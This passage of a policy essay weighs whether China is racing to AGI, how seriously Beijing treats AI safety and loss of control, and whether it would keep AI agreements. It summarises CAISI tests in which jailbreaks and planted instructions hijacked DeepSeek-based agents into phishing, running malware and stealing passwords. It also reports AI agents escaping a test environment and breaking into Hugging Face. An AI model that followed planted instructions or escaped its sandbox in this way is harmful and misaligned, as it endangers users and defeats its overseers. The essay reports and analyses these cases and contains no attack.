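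Wuhan illustrates how local the effort is. CSET puts the projected 2025 capacity of the city's several computing networks at 30 exaflops. If that figure refers to the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training, it equals roughly 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, shared among many users.

The 2026 plan calls for a national computing network. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium explains in the DigiChina forum that the network is meant to send work to data centres with spare capacity, because local governments had built too many without checking demand. Chan sees no sign that Beijing is taking data centres away from companies like Alibaba and Tencent. The plan also promises feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale" AI clusters. If the state built one and gave it to a single team, that would suggest Beijing was centralising AI development.

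Chan also counts Beijing's caution about importing Nvidia's H200 chips, and its support for open models, as signs that it isn't racing. The evidence from open models has become weaker since he wrote in February 2026. According to Asia Society's account of the 2026 conference, Beijing had reportedly considered limiting exports of advanced models. Such limits could protect an AGI effort, or just protect Chinese companies from foreign copying.

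### Four aims that the texts merge

When race advocates say that China is trying to "win" at AI, they may mean that it wants to lead an industry, catch up with the United States, build AGI first, or use AGI to rule other countries. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define a state as racing to AGI only if its main reason for speeding up AI development is to get there before others. They add that a race must have a finish, so there is no such thing as a "GDP race". By these criteria, trying to lead an industry is not a race because it has no finish, and trying to catch up need not be one because a country can do so without caring who is first.

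| Aim | Main evidence | How well it supports the aim |
|---|---|---|
| Leading an industry | The 2017 targets, "AI Plus", the current five-year plan | Very well, since Beijing says so openly |
| Catching up and ending dependence | Chip subsidies, "extraordinary measures" for weak points | Very well |
| Building AGI first | Company leaders' statements, state laboratories, a promise to "explore" | Fairly well for wanting AGI at some point, poorly for wanting it first |
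| Ruling others through AGI | Military AI, the party's general record | Poorly |

**Catching up** is hard to tell from racing while a country is behind, because both require it to go faster. In June 2026 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, still thought China was "trailing substantially", in a clip played on the Brookings podcast *The Beijing Brief* (2026). But Chinese confidence has grown. The researcher Meicen Sun told MIT FutureTech that five years earlier, Chinese science officials had mostly worried about falling too far behind. If China drew level, it would have to choose between staying level and trying to pull ahead, and its conduct would then reveal more about its intentions than it does now.

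Many people in China seem to expect to catch up quickly with whoever builds AGI first, which makes being first matter much less to them. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) records a January 2026 meeting called AGI-Next, held by Tsinghua University and the AI company Zhipu, where researchers from several leading companies spoke. One of them was Yao Shunyu, who had left OpenAI for Tencent. Chan quotes him as saying that "once a technical path is validated, Chinese teams can rapidly replicate" it, as they did with electric cars. Steve Hsu got the same impression from his conversations in Shanghai and Beijing in 2024. These are engineers and investors, however, and the leadership might think differently.

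Chan believes Chinese officials see AI as powerful but not a break in history, much like electricity or the internet. The German Marshall Fund's *China’s Next Technology Push* also finds that the five-year plan treats AI as a general-purpose technology and doesn't focus only on the frontier. Arcesati partly disagrees, writing in *China’s next five-year bet on AI* that for Beijing AI is "unlike any other general-purpose technology". Both views could be right if officials think AI matters more than the internet did but still expect to benefit mainly by using it widely.

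The claim that Beijing wants to **rule others through AGI** has the least support. To plan on this, Chinese leaders would have to believe that AGI gives its owner a decisive advantage, and they don't express that belief in any of the plans or statements above. "Intelligentised" warfare is one of their goals and a serious problem for Taiwan and the United States, but it means better drones, sensors and command systems, which China could have without AGI.

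The five-year plan proposes a more familiar kind of influence abroad, through a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, an AI platform for the countries in China's Belt and Road investment programme, and open-source systems for developers everywhere. Countries that came to rely on these would find it harder to defy Beijing, which is a good reason for other governments to offer alternatives. But this influence would fall far short of one state overpowering all the others.

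This evidence counts against OpenAI's claim that the party is "determined to overtake us by 2030", if overtaking means reaching AGI first. The date comes from a plan to lead an industry. The evidence doesn't address Amodei's fear of what the party might do with powerful AI if it got it.

### What secrecy could hide

Public documents can't show what the leadership says in private. The party could have told a few trusted companies to aim for AGI, or military researchers could be working on it. Xi could have read a secret assessment that AGI is close and agreed with it. A small team working on new algorithms would also be easy to hide.

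A large computing project would be much harder to hide, because it needs buildings, power lines, cooling and hundreds of thousands of chips that someone has to make or smuggle. China didn't announce the more than 100 missile silos it was building near Yumen, but American researchers found them in commercial satellite images in 2021. The lack of a visible giant cluster is therefore fairly good evidence that there wasn't one, at least until recently, but much weaker evidence about China's plans.

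Chan argues that if Beijing wanted to hide an interest in AGI, it would probably stop company founders from talking about it. This isn't very persuasive, because the founders' talk attracts investors and engineers, and a government could tolerate it while keeping its own programme quiet. Amadori and colleagues cite a Reuters report that China told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States because of security concerns, which suggests that Beijing may have something to hide. It evidently thinks that some of these people know things worth protecting. But those could be ordinary trade secrets, or Beijing could be worried that the Americans would detain someone.

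Beijing could also change its mind in less time than it would take to build a computing cluster. It owns part of a leading laboratory and has experience concentrating resources, and American talk of a race might persuade it to use both. ChinaTalk suggests watching for a radical concentration of money and chips together with a change in what leaders say in public. A change in rhetoric alone would be weak evidence, since Chinese plans have used terms like "battle" and "commanding heights" for years.

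## Is Beijing indifferent to AI safety?

Race advocates more often imply than state outright that Beijing doesn't care whether its AI is safe. They warn that American caution would let China win, which implies that China would be less cautious. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, quotes Vice President Vance's warning in Paris that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry", and Google's view that in the global competition over AI "policy decisions will determine the outcome". Neither remark is about how carefully Chinese developers work. Abiri calls the reasoning behind them the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that every month of extra speed does more for national security than any oversight could. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke write in *The Wire China* that American policymakers also hear that China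 has little intention of regulating AI and hardly discusses the risks.

A few statements are more explicit. Aschenbrenner wrote that the party "may well" skip precautions, and gave no source. Amodei went further in a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk. He called it "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down, and said that if the two countries were level, "we have to worry that what they build isn't safe". His evidence about the Chinese government's attitude was second-hand. He understood that American officials had tried to discuss AI safety with China and met little interest. In September 2026 he made the most definite statement, that projects linked to the CCP will run alignment risks that American companies are preventing. Like Aschenbrenner, he expected a close race to push both countries to keep going, but that could happen even if the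 Chinese government were cautious.

Whether Beijing is careless about AI safety depends on the danger, since a government can be strict about one and lax about another. Four dangers are relevant here. A chatbot may produce political content that the party forbids. AI may threaten public safety in everyday ways, such as through fraud, faked recordings or accidents. Someone may misuse a model to make a weapon or attack computer systems. And people may lose control of an AI system that pursues its own goals.

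### Tests of Chinese models

The best evidence for the claim is about misuse. Anthropic tests whether models will give out information about biological weapons that is hard to find on Google or in textbooks. Amodei told ChinaTalk that DeepSeek's model did "the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested", with no blocks at all against producing such information. He gave no figures. He did not think current models were literally dangerous in this way, but he expected they might be later that year or the next. Anthropic (2025) also told a House committee about its tests of the model.

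The US government ran a larger test that year. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards agency NIST, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, from OpenAI and Anthropic, on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's refusals, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also planted malicious instructions where agents, which carry out tasks on a computer, would come across them. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents built on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.

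This test was not politically neutral. Trump's AI Action Plan had called for evaluations of Chinese models, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced the results as proof that "American AI dominates". But a gap between 94% and 8% is too wide to blame on the announcement. A better objection is that the test would have missed any safety filters DeepSeek adds to its own service, because CAISI ran the weights on local machines instead, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. This probably doesn't explain the whole difference, though, because one of the American models, gpt-oss, also has downloadable weights.

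A newer Chinese model, GLM-5.2 from the Beijing company Z.ai, did better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it. The model also refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used a jailbreak, but it never refused in ten tasks that involved turning software flaws into working attacks. It answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than American ones. CAISI tested the American models with their companies' filters switched on, which accounts for some of the gap. The results suggest that Chinese developers can build decent safeguards when they try, and that they have tried less hard on biology.

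Once a company has released a model's weights, users can remove its safeguards. According to The Decoder, Amodei also objects that nobody can recall a released model. He worries most about biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defences would take years to build.

Chinese companies still release their strongest models this way. In *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, an essay on AI and global governance, Zhou Li celebrates three of these models, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3 (周, 2026). Zhou lists among their successes that GLM-5.3 beat the best American models in a test of reasoning about software vulnerabilities. Attackers would value that skill as much as defenders would.

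OpenAI and Meta have also released models openly, and doing so can help defenders. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, says that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents because more restricted American models were less useful. Still, the tests support race advocates' claims about misuse, at least where those claims compare Chinese companies with the leading American ones. The tests are weaker evidence about the Chinese state, which did not build these models but decides what their makers must check.

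### Rules on political content

Beijing requires companies to test their AI models extensively. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission describes the requirements in a text box in the same chapter that recommends a race to AGI. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023. Companies must go through a government security review and are responsible for what their models generate. They must prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model gives "safe" answers. They must also submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions the model will decline to answer, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the party.

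The commission treats these rules as a handicap. It writes that China "risks inhibiting its AI ambitions" and cites the Stanford scholar Xu Chenggang, who argues that an algorithm with restrictions everywhere is bound to be less capable. In the Bloomberg column *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke (2026) also calls China's AI regulations burdensome and says that lawmakers in Washington can no longer convincingly use China as an excuse for doing nothing.

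But a model that won't criticise Xi Jinping may still explain how to grow a pathogen. The rules slow Chinese developers down without necessarily making their models less dangerous in the ways that worry Amodei.

Race advocates could cite the censorship of Chinese models more than they do. CAISI found that answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of a set of party talking points when it was asked in Chinese, but with only 7% in English. Some of the difference may come from Chinese training data, which censors have already shaped, but it is also what one would expect if companies work hardest on what the regulator is likely to check. Beijing can evidently get companies to change their models when it insists, so the weak safeguards on biology suggest that it had not insisted on stronger ones. Beijing seems to have cared more about criticism than about misuse, though this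 doesn't mean it was indifferent to misuse.

China could use the same system for other purposes. It already has a routine way to keep unapproved chatbots from the public, and it could easily add several thousand questions about weapons to the test. Washington had no comparable power over American chatbots when the texts advocating an AI race came out.

### What *anquan* means

Official Chinese texts about AI are easy to misread because the word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". *Shipin anquan* is food safety, and *guojia anquan* is national security. An official who calls for AI *anquan* may be thinking of a chatbot that insults the party, a faked video, a foreign cyberattack or a machine that escapes human control. A translator who chooses the wrong English word can make an instruction to censors look like concern about runaway AI, or a sincere worry about accidents look like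 a policing matter.

The context sometimes shows whether a Chinese official means "safety" or "security". In September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, called for stronger AI security in all areas. He was worried that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could put China's critical infrastructure at risk, so "security" is the right translation, and his remarks are not evidence that Beijing fears its own models.

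The party's July 2024 resolution on reform is harder to interpret. It calls for a system to oversee AI *anquan*, which the official English version translates as "safety" and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke translate as "security". The call ends a paragraph on disaster relief, workplace accidents, food and medicines, and biosecurity, which suggests "safety". But the same sentence also covers cybersecurity, and the paragraph does not mention AI escaping control.

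Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment, concluded soon afterwards that AI safety had become a higher priority for Beijing but was still tied to geopolitical competition and technological progress. His reading seems fair. A resolution of this kind is more than a diplomatic gesture because it sets the agenda for ministries, but it does not oblige any company to do anything.

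The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which Premier Li Qiang announced at the World AI Conference in July 2025, is weaker evidence. It calls on countries to make AI safe, reliable, controllable and fair, and to develop technical standards together. Almost any government could agree to these goals, even without intending to act on them.

The charge of indifference is wrong when it comes to everyday public safety, where the evidence is firmer. Since September 2025 Chinese rules have required companies to label AI-generated content. The Straits Times reports that in May 2026 the internet regulator and other agencies issued guidelines for AI agents. Under these guidelines, developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users should have the final say over an agent's decisions. The party has political reasons to worry about faked videos and malfunctioning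 software, since both can cause unrest, but the public gets some protection whatever the motive.

### Fear of losing control

Loss of control matters most to the argument about racing, because it is the danger that would make a careful American project slow down. Chinese regulators have discussed it publicly since at least September 2024, when they issued a national framework on AI risks. They wrote that nobody could rule out a future AI that obtains resources by itself, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with people for control.

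The regulators have since strengthened the warning. The 2025 edition added that AI might make a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, and it made "preventing loss of control" part of a governing principle. According to The Straits Times, an expert commentary on the regulator's website said the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival. Version 3.0, of September 2026, warns of a "self-accelerating trend" in AI and calls for vigilance about whether this could exceed human control. Thorbecke notes that it also came out in English and was clearly aimed at Western readers, which is a reason to discount it a little.

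Xi Jinping said at the Shanghai conference in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control". On its own, the phrase could just mean that officials should stay in charge.

An essay that November in *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, was much less ambiguous. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"; 青原, 2026) says that frontier models already show signs of breaking free of human constraints, and that in an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. The essay uses *anquan* for this risk too, but here the word clearly does not mean censorship. Officials read *Qiushi* to learn the party's thinking, and the essay appeared there in Chinese, so it is harder to dismiss as a show for foreigners.

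According to *Trump on superintelligence*, a post by jacquesthibs (2026) on the forum LessWrong, Sheehan calls the essay's language on existential risk the strongest in such an authoritative outlet. The post also cautions that some readers may take the essay as the journal's opinion and not a change of policy, and that some Chinese readers understand the term for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of progress.

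The warning is also only one sentence in a long essay. It follows passages on deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons, and the essay goes on to criticise foreign export controls at greater length. The journal's website repeated the sentence eleven days later in a digest, 求是网's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), so its inclusion was deliberate. A companion digest on remedies, 求是网's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings, emergency plans and red lines. It also recommends giving industry room to experiment, and suggests that countries begin by cooperating on less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings and disaster relief, an unlikely starting point for anyone who expected to lose control of AI soon.

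The Chinese press has carried similar warnings from scientists. In *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (彭 and 曾), Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences tells a newspaper commentator that the central risks of superintelligence are failed alignment and loss of control, and that even a small mismatch with human values could end in catastrophe. Censors could easily have kept such views out of print, so the leadership at least tolerates them.

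None of this means that Beijing would slow down. The *Qiushi* essay doesn't propose a slowdown. Thorbecke reports that Beijing has dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering" and sees calls for a slower pace as an attempt to hold China back. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, suggested that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" so that they could "also feel the risks", though he accepted the need for balance. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", which is a step towards the self-accelerating AI that the national framework warns about.

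Chinese companies know about the danger too. A recent DeepSeek paper, co-written by the company's founder, calls the behaviour of AI agents "untrustworthy". In August 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 got round the limits of a British testing environment. But OpenAI's agents had done something worse a month earlier, breaking into Hugging Face.

In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, an article on *Qiushi*'s website, the Chinese commentator 钟 (2026) presents that break-in as proof that the United States leaves AI to the market and pays too little attention to safety. Race advocates accuse China of the same neglect of safety. 钟's argument is poor, because one company's accident is little evidence of what Washington wants. Americans make the same mistake when they use DeepSeek's test results to show what Beijing wants.

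Race advocates are wrong if they mean that Beijing ignores the danger of losing control of AI. They are probably right that the danger would not have led Beijing to stop on its own. But an American pause would give China a lasting advantage only if leads in AI last. Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. A gap that small would make a pause risky for anyone determined to stay ahead, but it also suggests that a few months gained by skipping safety work would soon matter very little.

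### Which rules would count

Official statements are somewhat stronger evidence of real concern in China than elsewhere, because officials' careers depend on following the party's line. The warnings about loss of control have also become stronger for three years running. But a government worried only about its image could have published all of these documents.

The legal record partly supports the sceptic. The State Council has been working on a general AI law since mid-2023, and in August 2026 a foreign ministry official was still telling a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up its research into broader legislation. The risk frameworks are only guidance. The 2023 rules on generative AI are binding, but they cover only services offered to the public in China, so a company can train a powerful model and use it internally without the review. The Straits Times adds that Chinese standards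 allow developers to commission outside safety assessments, and that Beijing has not proposed the kind of independent monitors inside AI companies that Anthropic wants.

Four measures would be much harder to dismiss:

- compulsory tests, before release, of whether a model helps people make weapons or tries to escape control, with the power to block a model that fails
- the same tests before a company publishes a model's weights, since it can't take them back afterwards
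- rules for powerful models that companies use only internally, where AI might first speed up its own development
- a duty to report dangerous incidents to the regulator

Enforcement would be even better evidence. If the regulator held back a profitable Chinese model because it gave too much help with pathogens, or fined a company for hiding a model's escape, Beijing would be accepting a real loss for the sake of safety. The Straits Times report, which credits Beijing with serious planning, describes no such case.

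The United States would have failed the same test when Amodei gave his interview. The caution he contrasted with China's was that of a few companies. He told ChinaTalk that no law required American companies to adopt policies for handling dangerous models, that they had done so voluntarily, and that some followed their policies better than others.

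## Would Beijing keep an AI agreement?

Race advocates often conflate two arguments for expecting an AI agreement with China to fail. One is that Beijing breaks its word, and the other is that any government would be tempted to break such an agreement to gain an advantage. China's treaty record is good evidence about the first but little evidence about the second, which would apply equally to two democracies that feared each other.

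Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. This is a pure example of the second argument, because in such a dilemma an unenforced agreement between the two states would fail even if both had kept every earlier promise.

### Why Aschenbrenner calls a treaty "fanciful"

Aschenbrenner relies on the second argument in "Situational Awareness", where he calls the hope of an international safety treaty "fanciful". He reasons that a government that fears AI enough to want a treaty will also see that falling months behind could mean staying behind for good, which gives it a reason to cheat. He limits this claim to a tight race, "at least in the early phase around superintelligence", and sees only a slim chance of a good enough treaty.

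Aschenbrenner explains his reasoning in a footnote that compares two kinds of arms control. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cut their nuclear arsenals, but each kept thousands of weapons. If one had secretly built a few hundred more, the other could still have destroyed it in return, so cheating would have gained it little. A world without nuclear weapons would be much less stable, because the first country to build ten could threaten all the others. He thinks a limit on AI would be like the second case, and that fast technical change makes any limit more fragile. "The temptation would be too great", he writes, for a "rogue upstart or a treaty-breaker".

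One of Aschenbrenner's historical examples is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which capped the battleship fleets of five powers. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits lapsed two years later. The treaty's collapse fits his argument, but by then it had held down battleship building for more than a decade. Aschenbrenner thinks a six-month delay at the right moment could be very valuable, so an AI treaty could be worth having even if it was sure to collapse eventually.

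He also asks how climate treaties have gone, and calls climate "a dramatically easier problem". It is easier in one important way, because secretly burning coal would not let a country overpower its neighbours, but it is harder in others. Almost 200 countries have to take part, and each pays for its own cuts while the whole world shares the benefit. Under the Paris Agreement, governments choose their own targets and face no penalty for missing them. Only two countries are close to the frontier of AI. A government that lost control of its own AI system would probably be among the first to suffer, so it would have a selfish reason to be careful, which a coal-burning country mostly lacks.

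### Whether his own plan requires trust

Aschenbrenner would offer China a deal once an American victory was certain, when Beijing would know it had no better option. Such a deal would require much less trust in Beijing than a treaty between equals, because Washington could punish a breach.

Aschenbrenner's plan would still need some verification. China would keep its scientists, its chips and, at least at first, its nuclear weapons, and it could sign the deal while continuing a secret project. To rule that out, the United States would have to inspect Chinese data centres or spy on them very thoroughly, which is hard to reconcile with the promise of non-interference that Aschenbrenner wants to offer. Sharing the "peaceful benefits" raises a similar problem, because a system that designs medicines could also help to design a pathogen. The plan might make verification easier, since the winner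 could use its AI to carry it out. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that AGI could help to monitor arms control agreements.

Aschenbrenner's precedent is the nuclear non-proliferation system, under which countries get help with peaceful nuclear power in return for not building bombs. He says American military power ultimately underwrites it, and calls it "the only path that's been shown to work". But the United States had a nuclear monopoly for four years without getting an agreement with Moscow. The two rivals drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty together, and it came in 1968, when the Soviet Union had thousands of warheads. This history suggests that enemies can agree on limits for everyone else while neither is winning, and it supports negotiating early at least as well as negotiating after victory.

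### The promises that Beijing broke

The texts that urge a race cite few broken promises, and the clearest charge is about trade. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission writes that many of the policies China adopted under its 2006 science plan "ran counter to the letter and spirit of WTO rules". China had accepted those rules when it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Other members can check compliance by bringing a case, and China has usually changed the disputed measure when it has lost. For example, it dropped its export quotas on rare earths in 2015 after a 2014 ruling. But a protected industry may have had years to grow before a ruling comes, and subsidies are hard to challenge when officials don't publish them.

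The wider debate about trusting China draws on three other cases.

The first is a September 2015 accord on hacking, in which Xi Jinping and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by computer to help its own companies. The accord still allowed ordinary spying on governments. By the following spring the security company FireEye was seeing far fewer break-ins by groups based in China, though the decline had begun in mid-2014, before the accord. The improvement didn't last. In late 2018 a senior official at the National Security Agency said that China was well outside the agreement, and American prosecutors charged two men with hacking technology companies in association with China's Ministry of State Security. Beijing denied the accusations.

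The accord had no inspectors. To show a breach, the United States had to identify who was behind an attack and then establish that its purpose was commercial, not military. The accord is the most worrying precedent for AI because it also concerned valuable technology that a state could take in secret. It seems to have had some effect for a year or two, even without any means of enforcement, and then failed as relations got worse.

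Beijing's clearest breach of an agreement concerns Hong Kong. In the Sino-British Joint Declaration of 1984, China promised the territory a high degree of autonomy, with freedom of speech, the press and assembly, for 50 years from 1997. In 2017 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the declaration a historical document that no longer had any practical significance. Beijing imposed a national security law in 2020 and rewrote the election rules the next year so that only approved "patriots" could stand. Britain then declared China to be in continuing breach of the declaration. Beijing says Hong Kong is an internal matter. Aschenbrenner includes the city in his list of the party's repressive acts but doesn't mention the treaty, though breaking it is better evidence for the claim that Beijing can't be trusted than most of the acts he lists.

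Compliance was easy to check in Hong Kong because events there were public, but Britain had no way to punish Beijing. An AI agreement would therefore need both inspection and a penalty that Beijing feared. The United States could provide that penalty by resuming the race.

In the South China Sea, the promise was vaguer. At a press conference with Obama in 2015, Xi said that China did "not intend to pursue militarization" of the Spratly Islands, where it was building artificial islands on reefs. Satellite pictures published the next year showed what looked like anti-aircraft guns on all seven of its outposts there. Beijing replied that these were defensive. Xi had only described an intention and had signed nothing, so he arguably broke no agreement, but anyone who had relied on his words would feel let down. China more clearly broke a commitment in 2016, when it refused to accept a tribunal's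 ruling that most of its claims in that sea had no legal basis. It had ratified the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, under which such rulings are binding.

### The promises it has mostly kept

China joined the treaty that protects the ozone layer in 1991 and agreed to stop making CFCs, the gases that damage it, by 2010. Around 2013, emissions of one of them, CFC-11, began to rise when they should have been falling. Matthew Rigby and colleagues used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace the source, and reported in 2019 that at least 40 to 60% of the rise came from eastern China. Investigators found factories using the gas to make insulating foam, the Chinese government cracked down, and emissions soon dropped.

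The offenders seem to have been private businesses breaking Chinese law. With AI too, Beijing might sign an agreement sincerely and then find that a company or a provincial government was ignoring it. The case also shows that compliance is much easier to secure when outsiders can detect cheating without anyone's permission, but AI development doesn't release a gas that they could measure.

On weapons, the record is decent but thin:

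- **Chemical weapons.** China ratified the ban in 1997, declared its former production sites and has accepted hundreds of international inspections. The United States still has concerns about some Chinese research.
- **Nuclear tests.** China signed the test ban in 1996 and has announced no test since then. Neither it nor the United States has ratified the treaty. In February 2026 an American official accused China of a secret test in June 2020. The head of the monitoring organisation said that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear explosion, but very small tests can fall below what the network reliably picks up.
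- **Biological weapons.** China joined the ban in 1984. The American government believes that it kept an offensive programme until at least the late 1980s, and says it can't tell whether China has since got rid of it. The treaty has no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme while belonging to it.

None of these agreements required China to give up something it thought decisive. It has never accepted a limit on the size of its nuclear arsenal, the closest parallel to a limit on AI, and it has been expanding that arsenal quickly. Its good record on other weapons therefore can't show that it would keep a promise to give up much more. Its bad record in Hong Kong and the South China Sea is also weak evidence, because Beijing had little to fear from a breach there, whereas breaching an AI agreement could restart a race that it might lose.

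### How inspection changes the question

If inspectors can catch a cheat in time, the other government's honesty matters much less. In the prisoner's dilemma, keeping the agreement is worth 3 if the other side does the same. Cheating is worth 4 if nobody notices, but only 2 if the other side finds out early and starts racing as well. With a 50% chance of detection, cheating is worth 3 on average, the same as complying. Above 50%, even a completely cynical government does better by complying.

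Aschenbrenner would object that a decisive advantage is worth far more than 4. If it is worth 10, cheating is worthwhile unless the chance of detection exceeds 87.5%. The numbers are only illustrative, but his argument shows that a larger prize requires better inspection, not that no inspection could be good enough. Detection also has to come quickly, because a yearly visit would be useless if a three-month lead really were decisive.

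The first difficulty in verifying an agreement is counting AI systems. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that tests of what a system can do are imprecise. Most verification proposals start with the chips that train AI, because they are easier to count than the systems themselves.

In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a three-part scheme. A register would track every advanced chip from the factory to its owner. Each chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model it was helping to train. Developers would keep records of their training runs, and inspectors would check that the fingerprints from a random sample of chips matched the records, rerunning small parts of the training where necessary.

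Random sampling makes this more practical than it sounds. Suppose a country has a million registered chips and secretly uses 100,000 of them for a forbidden training run. If inspectors can detect the run from any chip used in it, examining 50 chips at random gives them a 99.5% chance of catching it. If the run uses only 10,000 chips, the chance drops to about 40%, and inspectors would need to examine around 300 for a 95% chance.

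The scheme's main weakness is that the calculation assumes the chips are on the register. Companies have already sold millions of chips that don't store fingerprints, smugglers have moved many of them, and China makes its own. Beijing would have to open its chip factories to inspectors as well as its data centres. An expert might also tamper with the chips. Better algorithms reduce the number of chips that a dangerous system needs, so a limit that is safe today could be too high in two years. Anyone who stole a trained model wouldn't need a training run. Inspectors who can check a training run may also learn things that companies in both countries would hate to reveal.

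Satellites and ordinary spying would cover some of these gaps, since a very large data centre is hard to hide. Verification is therefore fairly promising for an agreement to limit the largest training runs, but much less so for one to stop research on algorithms, which a small team could continue almost anywhere. Aschenbrenner has a stronger case if AI progress comes to depend mostly on algorithmic research.

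### What the two governments have agreed about AI

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to open a channel on AI, which *Panda vs. Eagle* described as a promising sign. Officials met in Geneva the following May. Tarun Chhabra, who later joined Anthropic, co-led the American delegation. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and did not hold a second round of talks before Biden left office.

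In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. It was the first principle on AI and nuclear weapons that the two countries had agreed on, but they gave up little by agreeing, since neither leader was likely to want a machine to make that decision. Neither side can check whether the other is complying, because that would mean examining the software in its nuclear command system.

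Talks resumed under President Trump. After his visit to Beijing in May 2026, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the two leaders had agreed on a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how promising the new channels were. By July the two sides were planning a September meeting, which the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described as the first AI dialogue of Trump's presidency.

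Xi's state visit to Washington that September produced two agreements: a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a meeting due by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House account and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) describe both agreements the same way and differ only on what to call the technology. The White House said the two sides had agreed on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while Xinhua kept calling it artificial intelligence. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) adds that the two sides agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) notes that the summit left competition over technology unresolved.

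Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would count, or what each government would have to tell the other. A channel like this also works only if the other government answers. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between defence ministers, and Beijing refused. In July 2024 China suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. Refusing a call breaks no treaty, but Beijing's habit of cutting off contact to show displeasure would be dangerous in an emergency when hours mattered.

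The two sides' accounts of the next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, differ more seriously. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) doesn't mention this. It reports Xi saying that the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and make sure that AI "always remains under human control", which could cover weapons but doesn't specify them. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump, by contrast, warned that regulation could hamper innovation.

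Bessent also described the agreement in two ways. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", but also that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". A ship's defences that shoot down a missile automatically would break the first rule but probably not the second. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

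Xinhua's omission doesn't mean Bessent was wrong, because official summaries leave out a good deal. But if China later let an AI system launch a major attack, Washington would have no published Chinese promise to cite. Both presidents had at least announced the hacking accord in similar words.

These talks don't limit how powerful an AI system either country may build or let either inspect the other, so they can't show whether Beijing would keep an agreement with such terms. They do count against the idea that Beijing won't discuss the subject. The incident channel will provide a small test the first time one side has an embarrassing incident to report.

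### Whether Washington would keep its side

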